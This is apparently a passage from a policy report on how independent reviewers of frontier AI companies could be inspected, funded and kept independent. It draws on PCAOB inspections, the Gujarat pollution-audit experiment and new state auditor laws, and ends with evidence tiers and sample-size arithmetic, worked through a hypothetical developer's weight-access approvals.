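Financial auditing is the most useful comparison for the third role, inspecting private reviewers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Each year the PCAOB inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

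PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the process:

1. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which parts of them. They pick most because of risk and some at random. The firm has no say.
2. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members.
3. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still see a problem, they set it out in a written comment form, to which the firm can reply.
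4. The Board publishes a report. Part I.A lists the audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, and identifies each client only by a letter and usually its industry.
5. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay confidential for 12 months. If the firm has not fixed the problems to the Board's satisfaction by then, the Board can publish them.
6. Inspectors can refer serious matters to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB.

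The PCAOB has carried out the threat in step 5. In March 2026 it published more of an earlier inspection report because the firm had not dealt with certain quality control problems in time (PCAOB, 2026).

An AI regulator could adopt most of this process, provided the law lets it see the private reviewer's full report. If an accounting firm gave the hypothetical developer a clean result, the regulator's inspectors could ask whether the firm's staff had selected the 59 grants themselves or accepted a list the developer had prepared. Accepting the list would be a deficiency even if the developer had never broken its rule, because the firm would not have had enough evidence for its opinion.

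PCAOB inspectors, however, have no direct access to the client's managers or books. They see what the auditor kept and what the client has made public. If a developer had given its reviewer a falsified access log, inspectors working this way might find nothing wrong with the reviewer's file and pass it. An AI regulator would do better with the power to go back to the developer and check a few items itself.

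### Deficiency rates and what they can hide

The most widely used measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. These are the rates for the six largest firms, from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
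| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates probably overstate how often a typical audit is deficient, because inspectors mostly choose riskier audits. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. Even so, in 2023, two decades after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, about a quarter of the inspected Big Four audits lacked enough evidence for their conclusions. Homewood and colleagues rate these firms High for compliance reviewing. New reviewers of AI companies, with no inspector checking their work, are unlikely to do better.

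Inspection has not produced steady improvement either. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and later reached 26%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

The sharp fall in 2025 is good news only if the inspectors were as strict as before. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions the Big Four's results. It calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains their improvement, and estimates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It also notes that under President Trump the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and forced it to reduce its staff. The four firms' reports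 all had the same date the year before, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks. The post suggests this may mean that the board or the SEC removed some findings.

The post describes this explanation as speculative, and outsiders can't check it because the process is confidential by law. The calculation shows that luck is very unlikely, but it can't distinguish better audits from more lenient inspectors or a change in which audits they selected. The PCAOB is still a large regulator. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the budget awaits SEC approval and that the board plans to overhaul its inspections.

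Deficiency rates would be much less useful for AI reviews. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, but if only six AI developers had a compliance audit each year, one poor audit would move the rate by 17 percentage points. An AI regulator could instead inspect every audit and publish what it found in each.

### Whether the state makes a good reviewer

The main argument for a state reviewer is that a company can't dismiss it or decide what it sees. The state also doesn't depend on the company's fees, whereas a private reviewer who insists on seeing awkward records may lose next year's contract. A government may still not be neutral, because it may be a customer of the developer or want its own country's AI industry to win.

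Officials can also hold security clearances. A reviewer may need classified information to judge whether a company properly tested its AI's ability to help with nuclear weapons. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said that tests of weapons capabilities might need national security expertise, while third parties might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. But private contractors can get clearances too, and some review work, such as counting approvals, doesn't require one. Clearance is therefore a good reason to have officials do part of a review, but not all of it.

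Khan argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Five teams of six would be 30 people, which is a small number for a national government. The obvious risk is that governments still assign too few people. Khan also discusses a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effect would depend on CAISI's staffing.

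Those 30 people would be hard to recruit on a public salary, since anyone who can judge a frontier model could earn far more at a company that builds one. But governments already employ inspectors and accountants who can do the less technical work, and they can contract outside experts for the rest, as the Commission's rules allow.

Slow hiring is a related complaint, especially when new staff must wait for clearances. A standing list of experts helps, because most of the checks can be done before the experts are needed. Delay also does less harm to a compliance review than to a test before release. A month's delay in checking last year's 1,200 grants is a nuisance, but a month's delay in a pre-release test could mean that a dangerous model is on sale before the test is finished.

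Political pressure is harder to address. If the suspicion raised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is right, the US government weakened the PCAOB by replacing its board and cutting its budget, without changing the law that requires inspections. A government reviewer of AI companies would be at least as exposed, because governments regard those companies as strategically important. The best defence is a legal duty to publish results in a fixed form every year, which can't stop interference but makes it easier to spot. Doubts about the PCAOB arose because outsiders could compare its public reports and notice odd numbers. Private reviewers also face pressure, from the companies that pay them, and often nobody publishes the figures that would reveal it.

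The last objection is that people will tell a government reviewer less than a private one. An engineer who skipped an approval may admit it to a private reviewer but not to an official who can fine the company. The company's lawyers will also want to check every answer. The PCAOB's 12-month rule is a partial solution, because a firm that fixes its quality control problems within that time keeps them out of public view. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which helps when staff want to talk against their employer's wishes. Fines for misleading answers deter lies, but they don't encourage anyone to volunteer a problem. Private reviewers probably still have some advantage in getting staff to speak candidly.

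### Federal proposals in the United States

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part before putting a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. Congress has not passed the bill.

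The main House proposals of 2026 had private auditors review companies and the government supervise the auditors. Under the first, the draft Great American AI Act of June, CAISI would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit developers' compliance with the draft's transparency rules, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). California uses the same name for the auditors it designates. CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which would easily pay for 30 reviewers but would also have to cover its other work. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

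In July, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a separate bill on frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, a federal under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs and receive developers' reports of critical safety incidents. Each violation could bring penalties of up to $1 million per day, and both the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce the law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry.

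The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the proposals to the PCAOB model, and OpenAI endorsed it in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

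President Trump's administration preferred voluntary reviews. An executive order in June invited developers to submit advanced models for federal cybersecurity reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The White House accord followed in September.

In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter system in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models, government and third-party testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. The proposal has no legislative text, and an aide said its penalties were still open to discussion. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, so Cantwell may chair the committee from January, which would give her a much better chance of turning the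 proposal into a bill.

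## Accrediting reviewers and keeping them independent

A company usually chooses the private firm that reviews it, pays the firm's fee and decides whether to hire it again next year. This gives the reviewer a financial reason to decide, for example, that 3 missing approvals out of 59 are not a material deviation. The reviewer can also favor the client without lying, by agreeing to a narrower review or accepting a weak explanation.

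The same arrangement can drive out careful reviewers. Checking 59 records properly costs more than skimming them, and a client that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay the difference. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, makes this argument and calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors stand to gain from such rules, but evidence from India suggests that the problem is real.

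### The Gujarat experiment

The best field test of a remedy is a two-year experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid the private firm that audited it.

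The system already required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

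The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened, but not where or when.
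4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare both groups of audits with independent measurements.

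| | Plant hires auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" the limit means between 75% and 100% of it. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 41% did. The reforms greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

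Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and they reported more violations at the plants covered by the reforms. Since the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is a reason to doubt that licensing alone would be enough.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also raise the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues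 give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments mattered, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor on a flat fee who still needs the plant's business has a reason to be lenient, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take the fee and skip the work.

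### How far the result carries over to AI

The six companies that signed the White House accord have little in common with 473 mostly textile plants. Their reviewers also seem less likely to invent data wholesale, because a Big Four firm or METR would lose far more from a scandal than a small audit firm in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, but add that recent American history suggests such markets still need a regulator.

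Their evidence includes credit ratings, which are probably a closer parallel to AI reviews because raters have to make judgements about complicated companies. One study they cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake. This is worrying because a frontier developer could easily be a small reviewer's largest client.

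Random assignment would be the hardest of the four reforms to copy. Few organisations can review a frontier developer, and several of them already have contracts with one. A random draw could give a developer a reviewer that lacks the right expertise or works for a rival. Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer operates, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. An outside body could instead choose a reviewer from a short list and appoint it for, say, three years. The developer still couldn't dismiss the reviewer for an unwelcome report, which is the main benefit of assignment.

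Paying reviewers from a common pool would be much easier. In June 2026, the developer Anthropic published a policy framework that proposes government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. The framework also proposes exploring a licensing system. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on AI auditors by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal.

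Back-checks should work even better for company records than they did for pollution, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while last March's access log should be the same whenever someone reads it. Suppose a reviewer finds the 3 missing approvals and leaves them out of its report. If a second reviewer rechecks 12 of the 59 grants, about the same share as in Gujarat, it has a 50% chance of finding at least one of the three. Rechecking all 59 would still be a small job and would find all three, unless someone has altered the log.

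Judgements are harder to check with a second review. Two competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a company tested a model well enough, and a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will write. Paying reviewers for accuracy therefore suits the parts of a review that can be counted, but would probably do harm elsewhere.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI companies. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant's power cut off, and about 10% of the plants in the study had their utilities disconnected at least once in the year before the study began. The dirtiest plants cleaned up when honest reports made such penalties more likely. The White House accord has no penalties, so honest reports might change companies' behavior much less.

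### What Illinois and California require of reviewers

The Illinois General Assembly put its rules for auditors in the same Act that requires the audits. California passed two separate laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for expert AI auditors, called "independent verification organization" (IVO), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The enacted texts are in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

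| | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Auditors of large frontier developers | Auditors that want IVO status | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety | The state considers technical staff and ability to assess risk | The team must have the necessary skills between them |
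| Ties to the company | No financial interest in either direction | The state considers whether the auditor is free of the company's control | No relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Payment | Cannot depend on the results | Market rates, and cannot depend on the results | Reasonable pay is allowed |
| State approval | None | Designation | Registration |
| Date | January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

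Of the two states, only Illinois requires a company to hire an auditor, but it creates no licence for auditors. The Act does not say who an auditor must demonstrate its competence to, so in practice the company decides whether a candidate is qualified. State officials may not learn which auditor the company chose until they receive the report. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, complains that the Act relies on a profession that does not yet exist.

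The Act's ban on financial interests applies in both directions and has no minimum, so even a small shareholding could rule an auditor out. The Act's definitions don't make clear whether a commercial relationship, such as Accenture's heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, counts as a "financial interest". A cautious company would get legal advice before hiring an auditor with such ties.

The payment rule stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report. But the company has to retain an auditor every year, and the rule doesn't stop it from replacing one who writes a critical report. Auditors under the Illinois Act therefore still have a reason to please the company so that it hires them again, an incentive that did so much damage in Gujarat. The Act does require the report to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, and the lead auditor has to sign the results.

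SB 813 leaves most of the details to California's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds it has to consider include:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
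- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would be the IVOs' clients, so the agency should be careful about letting the engineers shape the rules on conflicts of interest.

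No company has to use an IVO, but the law offers a mild incentive. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, though the audit does not settle the case. The 2028 deadline applies to the criteria, not the first designations, so there may be no IVOs when the first Illinois audits fall due.

AB 1405 is closer to a licence. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so a review of whether a developer does so would probably count, even if the developer commissioned it voluntarily. Evaluation organisations that do such reviews would then have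 to register.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The state does not test the auditor's competence before registering it.

The conduct rules are more demanding. A registered auditor can't audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. For instance, an embedded evaluator that helped build a developer's monitoring system could not later audit that system. During an audit, the people working on it can't seek or accept a job with the company. The auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran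 the weights-approval system, left the developer eight months ago and joined the reviewer could not check the 59 grants.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law has no such waiting period, so a reviewer can begin job talks with the company right after finishing an audit. This is a serious gap because the companies under review are the obvious next employers for reviewers.

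Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by complying with their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. If an accounting firm and an evaluation organisation review a developer together, they will be subject to different rules and disciplinary bodies. The contract should therefore hold both to the stricter rule wherever the rules differ.

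The Government Operations Agency can remove a registered auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Removal would be a severe penalty, because the auditor could no longer do covered audits. But the law only provides for investigations after someone reports misconduct. It doesn't require anyone to routinely repeat part of an auditor's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat and as PCAOB inspectors partly do for financial audits. Outsiders rarely see enough of an audit to know that something is wrong, so a system based on complaints will probably miss many problems.

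### Virginia's study

Virginia considered licensing IVOs but ordered a study instead. Under HB 797 as introduced, the state's information technology agency would have licensed IVOs with help from a new advisory board (Virginia Public Access Project, 2026). The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. If the commission recommends one, it must also assess a licensing scheme and whether a state agency could run it. Its report was due by November 1, 2026.

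Delegate Cliff Hayes said in October that Virginia will regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner 2026, *Delegate*). The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill early that year if HB 797 works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The group supported the California laws, so its forecast may be optimistic.

### Whether standards or auditors should come first

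Business groups opposed California's register as premature. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wanted auditors to have professional credentials, clear standards and real consequences for misconduct. At a July 2025 hearing, the Chamber's witness warned that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

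The enacted law gives this objection some force. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so it allows for the possibility that none exist. It also requires auditors to display their registration number in all their advertising. The state must post a disclaimer on the agency's website that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees an official number in an advertisement may never read the disclaimer.

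Supporters reply that waiting for standards could mean waiting indefinitely. California legislators removed audit requirements from several AI bills, including SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The committee's staff concluded from the trade associations' letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. But without required audits, few firms have a reason to train auditors or develop standards. In a related argument in 2024, Anthropic said the way to find the right standards was to build a prototype testing regime and learn from it.

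Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, sets out its preferred system in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Government would set the safety outcomes, licensed organisations would compete to verify them, and AI companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. The weak point is the competition, which only helps if somebody rewards accuracy. Gujarat's certified auditors also competed for clients, and the result was cheap and inaccurate reports.

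The evidence from Gujarat also counts against the business groups' position. Auditors there had certification, a fixed report format and standard ways to measure each pollutant, which is far more than AI auditors have today, and they still reported false readings. Agreed standards make a bad audit easier to recognise, but only if someone checks it.

California partly settled the argument through its timetable. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have started in January 2027. The final version starts two years later, a year after the IVO criteria are due, which leaves some time for standards to develop. The legislature also dropped from SB 813 a planned commission that would have written standards for the audits themselves. The enacted law mostly covers who is fit to audit, so the standards will have to come largely from industry bodies, professional associations and experience.

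On balance, the supporters have the better case for a register. It makes auditors publish their methods and gives people somewhere to report misconduct, and neither requires a finished standard. The opponents' argument is stronger against early IVO designations. By designating an auditor, the state in effect declares that the auditor has shown expertise, and a mistaken designation could mislead customers for years.

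### Safeguards a company can adopt now

None of these laws will be fully in force when the six signers of the accord hire their auditors this month. A company that wants outsiders to believe the result can still put several safeguards into the contract.

Rotation is the most familiar safeguard, and probably the weakest on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could always find another plant. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission once testified in favour of compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but it was not adopted. In AI, frequent changes would also waste the months a reviewer spends learning a developer's systems. A single three-year term that the company can neither end early nor renew would work better than a yearly contract with a three-year limit, because the reviewer would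 not be seeking renewal, although it might still want work from the other five companies.

A reviewer that also earns large consulting fees from the developer could lose them over a critical report, even if its review contract is secure. American law already limits the other services that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit. An AI company could similarly ban its reviewer from selling it other services during the review and for a year afterwards. It could also include a waiting period for job offers, which AB 1405 lacks. The ban would leave fewer reviewers to choose from, because Accenture and the Big Four sell many services to technology companies and some evaluation organisations do paid research for developers. If a total ban would leave nobody qualified, the company could at least forbid work on the controls under review.

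The company can also have a committee of independent directors choose the reviewer, set the fee and decide on any dismissal. The managers who run the access system would then have no power over the people checking it. Directors still care about the company's reputation, so the reviewer would be independent of management but not of the company. The accord's timetable makes this harder, because the auditor is due a month before the board committee's target date for meeting. If the committee has not been formed by then, the current independent directors could choose the reviewer, or the company could sign a short first contract and let the committee make the longer appointment.

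Outside appointment goes furthest and is closest to what worked in Gujarat. The company would ask a university, a government institute or another body with no stake in the company to pick the reviewer from a list of qualified candidates. It would pay the whole fee in advance into an account that the outside body controls. The company could object to a reviewer because of a specific conflict or security problem, but not because it expected a tough review. The fee has to be high enough to cover a thorough review, which the market price in Gujarat was not. The outside body could also use part of the money to have a second firm recheck some of the records. A company may dislike giving up this much control, especially when a reviewer will see its most sensitive systems, but it could adopt this arrangement without any legal reform.

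Publishing conflicts of interest is the cheapest safeguard and can be combined with any of the others. A company could go further than the Illinois Act requires and publish who chose the reviewer, what the review cost, what share of the reviewer's income that represents, and what other contracts the two have had in recent years. It could also list recent job moves between them. If the reviewer of the hypothetical developer earned 40% of its income from that one client, readers would want a fuller explanation before accepting that 3 missing approvals out of 59 were immaterial. Income shares will tend to make small specialist reviewers look less independent than large accounting firms, for which even a big AI contract is a tiny share of revenue, so the published list should cover consulting work and business partnerships as well as the review fee.

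## What information the reviewer needs and what each source can prove

Even an independent reviewer can judge only what it sees. If the hypothetical developer showed its reviewer only the framework and an organisation chart, the reviewer would learn of the two-approver rule for access to model weights but could not find the 3 access grants that broke it. The contract therefore has to specify which evidence the reviewer will see as carefully as it specifies the reviewer's independence.

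Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers. The last column of this table gives the range of their confidentiality ratings.

| Tier | Typical sources | What they can prove | What they miss | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published documents, organisation charts, managers' signed statements, board minutes | Which rules exist and who is responsible for them | Whether anyone follows the rules | Public to medium |
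| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | That a procedure exists and how staff recorded particular cases | Unwritten habits and anything nobody recorded | Low to medium |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, meetings, team messages | How people do the work from day to day | How often something happens over a year | Low to high |
| Technical | System logs, evaluation results, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | What the systems recorded and how they respond | Why people acted as they did | Mostly high |

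The evidence gets more sensitive from top to bottom, but only roughly. Anyone can use a public model through its API (the interface software uses to send requests to the model), so the paper rates that access as public even though it belongs to the technical tier. The paper rates internal reports, including accounts of incidents, as low sensitivity. That seems too low, because a report on how someone stole model weights could help others steal them.

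The paper also classifies logs inconsistently. It mentions them when describing procedural sources but lists system logs as technical. If a contract promised "procedural information", the two sides could disagree about whether that included the access log, so it is safer for the contract to name the records.

### Turning a promise into a test

Some commitments are so loosely worded that no evidence could show a breach. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic commitment that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. The company could keep that commitment without ever consulting an expert. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating the conditions that trigger a consultation, which would give a reviewer something to check.

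"We protect our model weights" is just as hard to check until somebody turns it into a control, in steps like these:

1. **Commitment:** We protect our model weights.
2. **Objective:** Only people who need the weights for their work can reach them.
3. **Control:** Two authorised people, neither of them the requester, approve every grant before access begins.
4. **Test:** For a grant picked at random, find approvals from two different authorised people, both dated before access began.

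As well as checking for two names on a form, the test catches engineers who approve their own requests and approvals that arrive late. The company and the reviewer should agree on these details before anyone draws a sample. If emergency grants follow a different rule, the control has to include it. Otherwise the company can explain away each missing approval as an emergency after the reviewer finds it.

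The two-approver rule is a standard security measure, listed as "Dual Authorization" in the catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards institute. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces NIST's text, two authorised people must approve an action before it goes ahead. If the hypothetical developer's software worked like that, a grant with one approver should have been impossible, and the 3 gaps would mean somebody had bypassed the system. That would be more worrying than a manager forgetting to ask a colleague. A reviewer should find out early whether software enforces a control or people have to remember it.

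The same guidance suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Two friends who approve each other's requests all year would pass the test above every time. One control rarely covers a whole commitment, and this one also does not cover removing access when an engineer changes jobs. In a mock example, Homewood and colleagues use five controls to meet a single objective, which is to keep a safety case (the documented argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of threats.

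The company or a firm it hires usually writes the controls, so the reviewer also has to check whether they fully cover the commitment. A company could turn a demanding commitment into five easy controls and pass them all. The reviewer should ask whether a company could pass every control and still break the commitment, and report any gap it finds.

Some commitments don't suit a yes-or-no test. The paper describes a five-level maturity scale for a company's promise to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, the company makes few or no forecasts. At the third, which is often the target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in decisions. Maturity scales are expensive to create and encourage attention to paperwork, but they are better than treating forecasting as either present or absent.

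The paper's minimalist option, which takes the least effort, is to grade the framework's own sentences without translating them. This works for a sentence that is already specific, such as the two-approver rule, but two reviewers could give a vague sentence opposite grades on the same evidence. A company with limited time should probably write proper controls for the few commitments where failure would do the most harm and grade the rest as written.

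The choice of controls matters because reviewers tend to favour what is easy to count. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A review of an AI company could have as little effect if it tested fifty approval rules but skipped the company's promise to stop a dangerous release.

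### Following the weights case through the tiers

The reviewer of the hypothetical developer begins with structural sources. The framework contains the two-approver rule, the organisation chart shows that the head of security is responsible for it, and the board minutes record a manager's assurance that staff followed it all year. The reviewer can confirm from these that the rule exists and has an owner, but the minutes add little evidence that staff followed it.

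The paper's minimalist option would stop here. A reviewer using it could truthfully report that the company had adopted a two-approver rule, but many readers would take that to mean the company had followed the rule.

The developer's procedural sources are an access request form with spaces for two approvers and a guide that lists who may sign. The completed forms that the reviewer reads appear to be in order. They show that the people who handle requests know about the approval rule, but if someone granted access without a form, these records would not show it.

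In interviews, two engineers say that when the second approver is asleep in another time zone, staff open the access and collect the approval the next morning. The reviewer then asks an administrator to process a request while it watches (a walkthrough) and sees the system accept the request with one approval. The walkthrough shows that this shortcut is possible, and the engineers say it happens, but neither source shows how often. An engineer may exaggerate because the rule is annoying, or keep quiet to protect a colleague.

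Managers' answers need the same care. For audits of financial controls, the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, says that relying on inquiry of management alone "is not sufficient". Someone reviewing an AI company has no reason to accept weaker evidence. If the head of security says that approvals are always in place, the reviewer should treat that as a claim to check.

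Finally, the reviewer turns to the technical sources. It draws 59 grants from the access log and finds that 3 have no second approval. Because of the interviews, it also compares the times on the other 56, since an approval collected the next morning still breaks a rule that requires approval first. A reviewer who had started with the logs might have only counted names and missed the late approvals. Reviewers therefore have good reason to interview staff before testing records, and to return to them afterwards to ask about the gaps.

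Logs are strong evidence, but only of what the system recorded. An administrator who can edit the log can add a missing approval, so the reviewer needs to know who can edit it and whether edits leave a trace. The reviewer can also ask for a test account and try to obtain access with one approval. That would show how the system behaves now, although the company may have changed it since the 3 grants.

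Model test results, also in the technical tier, are harder to check than approvals. Suppose the company has promised in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release. The reviewer can use the log to confirm that the test ran, on which model version and when, but would have to repeat the test to check the score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends concentrating repeat tests on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

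Repeating a test sometimes exposes errors in the original scoring or shows that a small change in the questions changes the answer. But the reviewer needs nearly the same model and the exact questions to do this, and a model can give different answers to the same question. A different score therefore doesn't prove that the company misreported its own. The reviewer mainly needs to establish whether the company ran the test it promised, reported the real result and acted on it.

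### What a sample of 59 can show

The number 59 comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that 5% of the year's grants broke the rule. Each grant the reviewer drew would have a 95% chance of being in order, and the chance that all 59 were in order would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%. With 58 grants it would be just over, so 59 is the smallest sample that works. If all 59 had been in order, the reviewer could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the grants deviated, or fewer than 60 of the 1,200. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 with no deviations would turn up less than one time in twenty.

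Smaller samples prove surprisingly little. Ten clean records would only rule out rates above about 26%. To bring the limit down from 5% to 1%, the same formula requires 299 clean records. (It slightly overstates the number needed, because it ignores the fact that the reviewer is drawing from a list of only 1,200.)

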